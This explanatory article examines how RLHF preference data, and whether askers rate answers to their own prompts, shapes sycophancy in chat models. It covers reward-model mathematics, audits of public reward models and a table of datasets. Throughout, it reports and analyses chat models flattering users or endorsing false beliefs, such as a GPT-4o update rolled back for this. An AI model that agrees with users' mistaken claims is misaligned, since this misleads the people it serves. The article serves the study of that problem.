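# Separating the person asking from the person rating in preference data

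## Who asks and who rates in preference data

Preference data records which of two or more answers to a prompt a rater judged better. Companies use it to train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This process suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could not write a good one themselves. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives this as a core reason why the data works so well.

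In preference data, the person who picks the better answer is sometimes the person who asked the question and sometimes someone else. The difference may matter for sycophancy, chat models' habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user admitted to being unsure. They concluded that human preference judgments were probably part of the cause. Sycophancy has persisted in newer models, and in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because of it.

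### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user repeats the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains and asks for exercises to wake up the rest. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so the developer can sample two different answers to the same prompt. One accepts the premise and recommends puzzles and meditation to unlock the idle ninety percent. The other explains that people use practically all of the brain, with different regions busier at different moments, and suggests things that do help memory, such as sleep and spaced practice. A mixed pair is a comparison like this one, between an answer that agrees with the asker's stance and an answer that corrects it.

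When a rater reads two answers and picks one, the record keeps the prompt, the answers and the choice, but usually not the reason. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but used the marks only to drop the weakest preferences and gave every remaining choice equal weight. So a rater who picks the brain exercises because she believes the myth produces the same record as one who picks them because the other answer seemed curt. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

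Developers collect many thousands of raters' choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer to any prompt. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers' scores matches the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Under the usual formula, equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point gap means about a 73% chance that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a reward model built from about 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

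In the last stage, the chat model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chat model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. People no longer rate the answers at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model applied the preferences it had learned from their raters' comparisons to questions that no rater had judged. If raters often prefer answers like the one with the brain exercises, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that endorse the user's premise on other topics too.

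### Askers, raters and the designs that join or separate them

The asker is the person who wrote the prompt, which contains their own question, belief or problem. The rater is the person or model that chooses between the answers. A label is first-party if the asker is also the rater, and third-party otherwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call a collection design author-coupled when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, and independent when different people do. They conjecture that author-coupled data leads to more sycophantic models.

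Bai and colleagues used an author-coupled design, in which a crowdworker typed a message, saw two responses, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. In the longer version of their instructions, they asked workers to consider whether a response was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me", so the workers were rating as the people who had asked. Ordinary use can also produce first-party labels. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen with two answers side by side for the user to choose between. In the brain example, the first-party rater is the person who asked for exercises and has just read that there is nothing to wake up.

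In author-coupled labeling, the person who writes the prompt also chooses between the responses, but that person may not hold the view in the prompt. For example, Bai and colleagues wanted their model to learn to contradict the user, so they encouraged their regular workers to try nonsense requests, such as asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. A worker who asks that and then rates the answers has no belief to defend.

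InstructGPT relied mostly on independent labeling. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses to prompts, many of them submitted by customers and some written by contractors. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. A rater in this position has no stake in the ten percent figure unless he believes it himself.

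In an in-between case, a developer tells an outside rater to judge as if they were the asker. For example, in its instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to consider, for borderline choices, which output they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Their labels are still third-party labels, since they did not write the prompts, but they have to imagine what the asker would like. Some will imagine a person who is disappointed to lose the exercises, others a person who is glad to learn the truth, and it is hard to know in advance which one a rater will imagine. Developers can also use an AI judge, a language model that chooses in place of a person. An AI judge is an outside rater too, and developers can also instruct it to judge as if it were the asker.

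### Warranted and inappropriate agreement

Validation bias is a rater's tendency to favor an answer more than its merits warrant because it endorses the asker's stance. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises the concern that a response may get a good rating for agreeing with the user rather than for being accurate or useful. Because validation bias is a property of raters, its link to sycophancy, a property of the trained model, needs separate evidence.

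The clause about merits matters because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Suppose a student writes that a sleepless night will hurt her recall in tomorrow's exam and asks whether to stop studying and go to bed. A good answer agrees with her, and a rater who prefers it to an answer that quibbles has judged well. An answer that accepts the ten percent myth, however, agrees with a false claim. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) base their measurements on this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They count agreement as appropriate when the user's claim is valid, their preference is genuine or their experience deserves acknowledgment, and as inappropriate when it endorses a claim, plan or self-assessment that needs correction, qualification or challenge.

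Many of the claims people make to a chat model are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort claims under seven labels, which allow for claims that are partly valid, contested among experts, grounded in faith or values, or impossible for an outsider to verify. An outsider can't verify a user's report of feeling humiliated at work, for example, but it would be obtuse to treat it as an unproven hypothesis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also count a strong challenge to a valid claim as a failure, which they call inappropriate pushback. A simple tally of how often agreeing answers win therefore cannot measure validation bias, because a rater who always sided with the correcting answer would score zero and still be a bad rater.

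Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons a rater might favor the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. In self-agreement, the rater prefers the answer that matches their own belief, and so rewards the error when they share it with the asker. In courtesy toward the asker, the rater does not share the belief but prefers the answer that seems more supportive or lets the asker save face. Having an outsider rate instead of the asker should affect these differently. An asker who sincerely believes the myth always brings that belief to the rating, while an outsider shares it only some of the time, though perhaps quite often if the misconception is common. Courtesy could remain just as strong, since a stranger can be as kind as a friend, and perhaps kinder if instructed to be.

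### Three choices that projects often change together

A developer designing a preference dataset can independently choose whether the asker is also the rater, how much expertise the raters have, and what to put in the rater guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as better. For example, the believer in the ten percent myth could rate the answers to her own question under guidelines that favor correcting false premises, and she might still pick the exercises because she does not know that her premise is false. A neuroscientist would know, but might still pick the exercises if told to reward warmth above everything else.

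OpenAI changed its labeling guidelines during the InstructGPT project, for reasons unrelated to who wrote the prompts. Contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and instructed contractors that an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should refute the premise.

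Comparisons between projects are much harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about what was helpful, and picked out good workers by spot-checking their writing. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect much fact-checking. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors partly on agreement with the researchers' own rankings, wrote detailed instructions, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, while OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures come from different pairs of people, on different prompts, after different screening. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the lower figure doesn't show that people judge answers to their own questions oddly.

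Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach a similar view after comparing three public datasets, including the one Bai and colleagues released and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from competing models. They argue that the preference a dataset records depends on who is asked, what examples they see and what judgment the protocol calls for.

The mix of prompts also matters. The largest InstructGPT model learned from outside raters, yet when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained few prompts with false premises. If so, even better-placed raters would have had little chance to reward a correction, because they would have seen few pairs in which one response corrected a false premise and the other accepted it.

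Separating the two roles also has drawbacks. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater who has only read the prompt may misjudge what the user intended, and their contractors could not see where an answer would be used. Perhaps the person asking about the idle ninety percent of the brain knows it is a myth and wants a training routine for a film character. The asker would know this, but an outsider would probably mark the useful answer down. Outside ratings are also an imperfect standard for checking askers' ratings. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers review each other's conversations and found that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Authors who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between responses was harder.

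Lambert notes that using separate raters also makes long conversations impractical to collect. The next message depends on which answer won, so the rater has to choose while the asker waits. Lambert lists whether prompt writers should label their own comparisons as an open question, and credits John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, with inspiring it. Outsiders have little evidence to settle it because, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. It is also unclear whether changing who rates changes how much the data rewards agreement, and what is lost by the change.

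## How agreement in the labels becomes agreement in the model

Shapira and colleagues analyze mathematically how a preference for answers that agree with the user passes from the labels to the reward model and then to the chat model, and identify which feature of the labels makes a model more sycophantic. They assume an idealized process with unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a training algorithm that finds the best solution exactly.

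### From choices to scores

The analysis takes one prompt at a time. Suppose the prompt conveys a false belief, like the request for exercises to wake up the idle ninety percent of the brain. In the simplest version, every possible answer either endorses the belief or corrects it. A model's sycophancy is the probability that it endorses the belief, averaged over only the prompts that convey false beliefs.

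The usual formula for linking choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(z)]))

Solving for the scores, and writing P for this probability, gives

r(y) − r(z) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of a win. It is zero when the two answers win equally often, positive when y wins more often, and negative when z does. A 73% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 1, the one-point gap described earlier. The same change in win rate requires a larger change in log-odds near 0% or 100%. Going from a 50% to a 60% win rate takes 0.4 points, while going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4.

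Shapira and colleagues summarize the labels with a mixed-pair bias statistic, here called B. Imagine drawing one agreeing answer and one correcting answer at random from those the chat model would give before RLHF. B is the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs, where P = P(agreeing answer beats correcting answer)

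They summarize the reward model with the mean reward gap, which is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Their Theorem 4 shows that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof also shows that the two numbers are equal. With unlimited data, the reward model reproduces every win rate, so the score gap in each mixed pair equals the log-odds for that pair. B is the average of those log-odds, so it equals the average score gap. If B is 0.5, agreeing answers will score half a point higher on average.

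Comparisons between two answers that agree with the person asking, or between two that correct them, do not create this gap. A dataset could contain thousands of careful choices between clear and clumsy corrections without establishing whether an answer that corrects should score higher than one that agrees.

B is also defined for each prompt rather than each topic. If raters prefer answers that favor a tax cut when the asker supports it, and answers that criticize it when the asker opposes it, B is positive for both prompts. A reward model could therefore learn to reward agreement even from a dataset with equal numbers of prompts on each side, so balancing the opinions in the prompts does not remove the bias.

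### Why a majority of wins can mislead

Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average score from the reward model, so simply counting wins can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten of the agreeing answers to the brain question are harmless and beat corrections 60% of the time. The remaining one in ten recommends a dangerous drug and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly below the corrections on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100% if the rare losses are lopsided enough.

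Real choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting answers, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. In this example, B is +0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model gives the agreeing answers a mean score 0.07 lower than the correcting ones.

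A large enough bias survives a poor fit, however. Suppose that on mixed pairs all the win rates, both the real ones and those the reward model predicts, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and that the predictions miss the real rates by ε on average. Theorem 5 then guarantees that

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

For instance, if the win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, any B above about 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers get the higher mean score. The guarantee weakens quickly when some win rates are close to 0% or 100%, because δ is then small and the subtracted term is large.

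### From scores to behavior

In the last stage of training, the ideal trade-off between high scores and the penalty for straying has a known form:

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here β is the optimization strength, which is high when the penalty for straying from the original model is low, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. If β is zero, nothing changes. If β is 2 and one answer scores one point above another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is multiplied by about 7.4. Training in this idealized form only reweights answers that the model could already give.

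Theorem 1 follows from this formula. For any behavior that an answer may or may not show, the change in its frequency equals the covariance between the behavior and the weight e^(βr), measured on the starting model's answers and divided by Z. In other words, training makes a behavior more common exactly when the answers that show it carry more weight on average than the answers that do not. If the behavior is agreement with a false belief, the result simplifies to

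change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting agreement rate, m₁ is the average weight among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight among correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided. A model that already rejects the ten percent myth almost every time offers training very little agreement to amplify.

When optimization is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends only on the mean reward gap (Theorem 2). If the reward model fits the data, that gap equals B, and raters' choices on mixed pairs therefore determine the direction of the change.

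Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much more. In an invented example, one correction in twenty scores 5 and the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.25 and the mean reward gap favors agreement. If the model starts out agreeing 40% of the time, training with β at 0.5 raises that rate to 41%, but training with β at 1 lowers it to 18%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few high-scoring corrections. Similarly, if a few flattering answers scored very high, strong optimization could increase agreement even when the mean gap favors correction. So even an exact measurement of B may give the wrong forecast for a heavily optimized model.

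Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one that scores highest. For this method, best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result (Theorem 3):

change in agreement rate = N × covariance between agreement and U^(N − 1)

where U is the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking of the answers matters here, and the size of the gaps drops out. If every agreeing answer scored a hair above every correcting one, a model that agreed 40% of the time would agree 87% of the time under best-of-4, because one agreeing answer among the four would be enough.

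### The tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement, using three public ones with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took factual questions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues in which the user either tentatively suggests an answer or challenges a model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For example, one user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and thinks it does. For each prompt, the researchers had a model generate 128 answers, telling it to support the user's stance in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64.

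Corrections had the higher mean score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

The two sets of answers may also have differed in ways other than agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging or confident style, which a reward model could score highly regardless of agreement, and they did not control for length. Some of the prompts also don't fit the idea of a false belief well, such as one that asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue.

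They then checked whether the sign of the gap predicts behavior. They split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher mean score, and applied best-of-N selection to a different chat model from the one that had written the 128 answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had. A pattern like this was expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers. But the second model wrote its answers without being told which side to take, and the prediction still held, so the gap was not just a product of the two instructions.

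Other reward models differ much more from one another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them, after getting a question right, switched to a wrong answer the user suggested. On a set of multiple-choice math problems, a DeBERTa model switched 87% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series 25% of the time. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the figures were 55% and 22%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model switched less often than the 0.6-billion-parameter one on all four test sets, whereas Shapira and colleagues had found that larger public reward models were no better. The tilt toward agreement probably depends a good deal on the model and its training data.

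A separate question is how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from preference training. Shapira and colleagues found that one chat model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open model families at every stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

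This mixture of rises and falls fits the theory better than the paper's title might suggest, because the theory predicts a rise only on prompts where agreeing answers carry more weight, and a fall elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three families the chosen answers in the preference data matched the models' internal representation of sycophancy more closely than the rejected answers did. Their models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so raters' biases could have entered at that earlier stage, through another company's model. Still, changing who rates the answers is likely to affect only part of a model's sycophancy.

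### Self-agreement, courtesy and the conjecture

The mathematics starts from a given B and does not explain why raters would favor the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons, self-agreement and courtesy toward the asker, and both raise B in the same way.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labeling, in which askers rate the responses, will make both reward models and chat models more sycophantic than labeling by separate raters. They reason that if self-agreement contributes a lot to the bias B, the bias should be strongest when askers rate. They neither prove nor test this conjecture. If most of the bias were courtesy, the two designs might differ very little.

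*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, also suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and so lead reward models to favor sycophantic answers. But the second step depends on whether raters are judging answers to their own questions. When they are, believers favor answers that endorse the myth and skeptics favor answers that reject it. In both cases the preferred answer agrees with the person who asked, so a reward model can learn to favor agreement with the asker.

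An outside rater with the same habit favors answers that match their own beliefs, whoever is asking. A believer rating answers to a skeptic's question, for example, would pick the one that contradicts the skeptic. Over many raters, this habit pulls the reward model toward popular beliefs rather than the asker's, so the result looks like sycophancy only when the asker's mistake is a popular one. Raters who instead favor agreement with the asker out of courtesy pull the model toward the asker's belief, whatever they believe themselves.

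### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every asker holds some false belief. Raters who share the belief pick the agreeing answer in a mixed pair 75% of the time, and raters who don't share it do so 35% of the time. If the askers rate the answers themselves, agreeing answers win 75% of the pairs, and the log-odds are ln(0.75/0.25), or +1.10.

If independent raters judge the pairs instead, and 20% of them share the belief, agreeing answers win 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 35% = 43% of the pairs, and the log-odds are −0.28. Changing who rates reverses the sign of the bias, even though the new raters are no more careful or better informed.

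Suppose that the chat model agrees with the belief 40% of the time before RLHF, that β is 2, and that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another. The starting odds of agreement are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With the askers' labels, the exponential formula multiplies these odds by e^(2 × 1.10), which is 9, and the agreement rate rises to about 86%. With the independent raters' labels, it multiplies them by e^(2 × −0.28), about 0.57, and the rate falls to 27.5%. Because β is 2, training squares the odds in the labels, so the askers' 3 to 1 preference for agreement multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 9.

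The result depends heavily on who the independent raters are. If 70% of them share the belief, agreeing answers win 63% of the pairs, the log-odds are +0.53, and the model still becomes more sycophantic. With these numbers, the log-odds are positive when more than 37.5% of the raters share the belief. Politeness can also undo the benefit of using independent raters. Suppose again that only 20% share the belief, but politeness leads the others to pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time instead of 35%. Agreeing answers then win 59% of the pairs, and the log-odds are +0.36.

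| Who rates (invented numbers) | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Model's agreement rate after training, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askers, who all hold the belief | 75% | +1.10 | 85.7% |
| Independent raters, 20% of whom share it | 43% | −0.28 | 27.5% |
| Independent raters, 70% of whom share it | 63% | +0.53 | 65.9% |
| Independent raters, 20% of whom share it, with courtesy | 59% | +0.36 | 58.0% |

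Separating the asker from the rater removes the bias toward the asker's beliefs only where the raters don't share them. It should help most with mistakes peculiar to the asker, such as too high an opinion of their own business plan, and least with common misconceptions, such as the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. Recruiting raters from the same population as the users would preserve the misconceptions widespread in that population.

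Comparing raters with one another would not reveal a mistake they share, because they would agree on it. Factors other than beliefs could also skew many labels at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort labels, and that the distortion persists through reward modeling. An outside rater's state can also change, so using outside raters would not necessarily prevent this distortion.

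### Evidence on the conjecture

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published direct test of the conjecture, which Shapira and colleagues put forward in February. Such a test would have askers and outsiders choose between the same answers, train one model on each group's choices, and compare how sycophantic the models are. Sharma and colleagues had earlier run an experiment with independent crowdworkers, but it had no group of askers for comparison.

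The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is the closest thing to a test since then. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset from Bai and colleagues and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena. In both, people judged answers to their own prompts. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 points.

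This result does not count as support for the conjecture, because Community Alignment is not an independent dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, describes a mixed design. Annotators chose among four answers, both for prompts that the researchers supplied and for prompts that the annotators wrote. After the first turn of a conversation, the annotator always wrote the next message. A good part of the dataset is therefore author-coupled, so the small difference cannot come simply from having outsiders rate.

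Community Alignment also differs from the other two in its topics, annotators, and candidate answers. Its annotators came from five countries, and the researchers generated the answers to cover a wider range of values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the labels, so the audit could not show whether any of these differences affects a model's behavior.

The mixed design offers a better comparison than the one between datasets. Researchers could take only the first turns and compare choices on prompts that annotators wrote with choices on prompts they were given. The raters, the instructions and the method of generating answers would then be largely the same. The prompts would still differ, and people writing prompts for a paid task may not express their own beliefs, so the comparison would have to match prompts that contain similar mistaken claims. A cleaner experiment would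 take the prompts that annotators wrote and have other annotators choose among the same four answers. Any difference in how often the agreeing answer won could then come only from who was choosing.

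## Who writes the prompts and who rates them in published pipelines

To test whether people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts than when they rate answers to someone else's, researchers need to know who wrote the prompts in each dataset and who rated the answers. Later papers sometimes get this wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's dataset chose the more helpful response as if they had written the requests, but they actually had written them. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies have disclosed about their training, Chalkidis (2025) treats OpenAI's customers as a source of preferences for InstructGPT and finds it unclear how they could have rated answers without guidelines. The customers only supplied prompts, and OpenAI's contractors ranked the answers.

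### Raters who write their own prompts

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") has two parts, in which workers had opposite goals. In the helpfulness part, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers ask for help with any text-based task and pick the more helpful and honest response. The longer instructions also warned workers to "be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!" A worker who believed the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains could have followed this instruction carefully and still had no reason to doubt the brain exercises.

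In the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of two responses. Training treats the picked response as the worse one, so a worker who picks the response that goes along with the robbery is marking down the more agreeable answer, even though the same worker wrote the request. This part supplied about 44,000 of the project's 162,000 comparisons, so any single figure for the whole dataset averages over two different kinds of first-party label.

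Early in the project, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data, so their habits may have had a large effect on what the reward model learned. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes in a comparison of datasets that the released version does not separate the choices by worker, so outsiders cannot easily check for this effect.

Meta used the same basic design on a larger scale. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different variants of the model, using criteria that Meta supplied. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way, again with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, annotators wrote adversarial prompts. They note that annotators agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different, so people other than the prompt writer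 must have judged at least some of the pairs, but their description of the procedure doesn't give the number of raters per pair.

Annotators also marked how much better the chosen response was, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Unlike Anthropic, Meta built these marks into the reward model's training, through the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

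where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the margin m is larger when the annotator reported a stronger preference. With m at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A positive margin pushes the scores further apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that askers prefer the agreeing answer 75% of the time. Without a margin the best-fitting score gap is 1.10, and with a margin of one point on every choice it is about 1.78. If askers feel more strongly when an answer takes their side, a reward model trained in this way will learn a larger bonus for agreement than a count of their choices would suggest.

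Both projects relied on paid workers, who may not have cared much about their own questions. Chatbot Arena, which exists mainly to rank models, gets its prompts from people who choose to visit the site. Many visitors presumably want an answer, although some come to test the models with riddles.

PRISM, a research dataset, falls in between. Its 1,500 participants talked to models about something related to their values, and each judged the answers in their own conversation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* counts 27,172 comparisons, with one participant per prompt. The first answers came from a pool of 21 models, and later answers came from the model the participant had preferred. A participant who chose an agreeable model at the start would probably see fewer corrections afterward, and so have fewer chances to choose an answer that corrects them.

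### Raters who judge other people's prompts

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the clearest examples of independent labeling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered, and WildChat, a much larger public collection of chatbot conversations. Seventeen models wrote new answers. To compare the answers, the companies Scale AI and Translated recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, including specialists for science, code and languages other than English.

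Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. They rated the pair on a six-level scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or marked both as invalid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three scores that agreed most. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference also had three to five annotators per item but is smaller, with 9,125 comparisons to its successor's 40,476.

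This procedure discards some of the disagreement that is relevant to studying validation bias. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which even the three closest scores were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. In some of these pairs, one annotator may have rewarded kindness and another a correction. The filtering also helps explain the very high agreement they report, a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

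OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, had unpaid volunteers write prompts, write answers and rank answers as separate tasks, so the person ranking was generally not the person who had asked. Wang and colleagues group it with HH-RLHF as an early dataset with limited quality controls, but in HH-RLHF the person rating the answers was generally the one who had written the prompt.

Outside raters can also receive different instructions about whose wishes count. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, gave raters a ready-made prompt with two responses and defined the more helpful one as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to infer what the writer of the prompt intended. Given the request for brain exercises, a rater following Lambert's instructions would consider which answer they would want for themselves, and a believer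 in the myth might well want the exercises. A contractor following OpenAI's instructions would consider what the writer wanted, which leaves more room for courtesy. Both produce third-party labels, but Lambert's instructions seem more likely to produce self-agreement.

### Datasets that mix the two

InstructGPT's prompts came from both customers and contractors, because OpenAI's customers rarely sent the kind of prompt needed at first. To train the earliest versions, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write instructions. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on use cases that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Contractors writing this last kind were already imagining someone else's needs.

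Chalkidis counts about 10,000 prompts from contractors and 41,000 from customers in the comparison data, including prompts that OpenAI held back to check the reward model. About four-fifths of the prompts came from people who never rated an answer. Contractors could have ranked answers to their own prompts, but with about 40 contractors, random assignment would have given a contractor's prompt back to its writer only about one time in 40. Third-party labels therefore probably made up nearly all of the data. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment per comparison in most cases.

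Community Alignment, which Meta collected in 2025, mixes the designs more evenly, since annotators judged answers to both supplied prompts and their own. The supplied prompts came from a Llama model, which generated 1,146 of them in English, and translators put them into the other languages. These prompts therefore have no asker whose beliefs a rater could share or want to avoid contradicting.

The researchers also told the model to avoid several topics, including politics, misinformation, and physical and mental health. People often hold mistaken beliefs about these topics, so the supplied prompts probably contain few such beliefs. This makes it harder to learn about validation bias by comparing annotators' choices on supplied prompts with their choices on prompts they wrote themselves.

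For both kinds of prompt, the researchers told annotators to rank responses by "how well they align with your personal preferences, values, and interests" and to ignore what the company or other people might value. This is close to what Lambert asked of outside raters. Unlike most other datasets, this one includes judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 sets of responses, which show how much raters differ on the same item, and written explanations for 44% of the annotators' choices.

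### The roles side by side

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who rated the answers | Basis for the choice | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworker | More helpful and honest, or more harmful in the harmlessness part | One |
| Llama 2 | Paid annotators | The same annotator | Meta's criteria for helpfulness or safety | At least one; number not given |
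| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | The same visitor | Own preference | One |
| PRISM | Research participants | The same participant | Own preference | One |
| Community Alignment, supplied prompts | A language model | Paid annotators | Own preferences, values and interests | At least ten for 2,582 sets of responses |
| Community Alignment, annotators' prompts | Paid annotators | The same annotator | Own preferences, values and interests | One |
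| InstructGPT | Customers (about 80%) and contractors | Contractors | What the writer of the prompt intended | Mostly one |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Generally other volunteers | Ranking by quality | Several |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | ChatGPT users | Paid annotators | Written guidelines | Three to five |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot users | Paid annotators, some of them specialists | Written guidelines, with web search | Three to five |

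The number of raters tends to change along with the design. When askers rate their own conversations, each item usually gets one judgment, while the HelpSteer datasets combine three. Combining judgments can itself change the measured bias. If each rater independently picks the agreeing answer with probability p, a majority of three picks it with probability

3p² − 2p³

A majority vote exaggerates whichever way the individual raters lean. In a hypothetical case where each outsider picks the agreeing answer 43% of the time, a majority of three picks it about 40% of the time, and the log-odds move from −0.28 to −0.42. If courtesy raises the individual rate to 59%, the majority rate is 63%, and the log-odds rise from +0.36 to +0.55. The HelpSteer datasets average scores instead of counting votes, but averaging has a similar effect on the direction of the final label. A fair comparison with askers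 would use single judgments from outsiders.

Among the datasets in the table, people who ask about a real problem and then judge the answers appear reliably only in Chatbot Arena, and perhaps in parts of PRISM and Community Alignment. If sincere belief drives validation bias, the other author-coupled datasets may understate how much that bias would affect labels from ordinary users, such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI has used in training ChatGPT.

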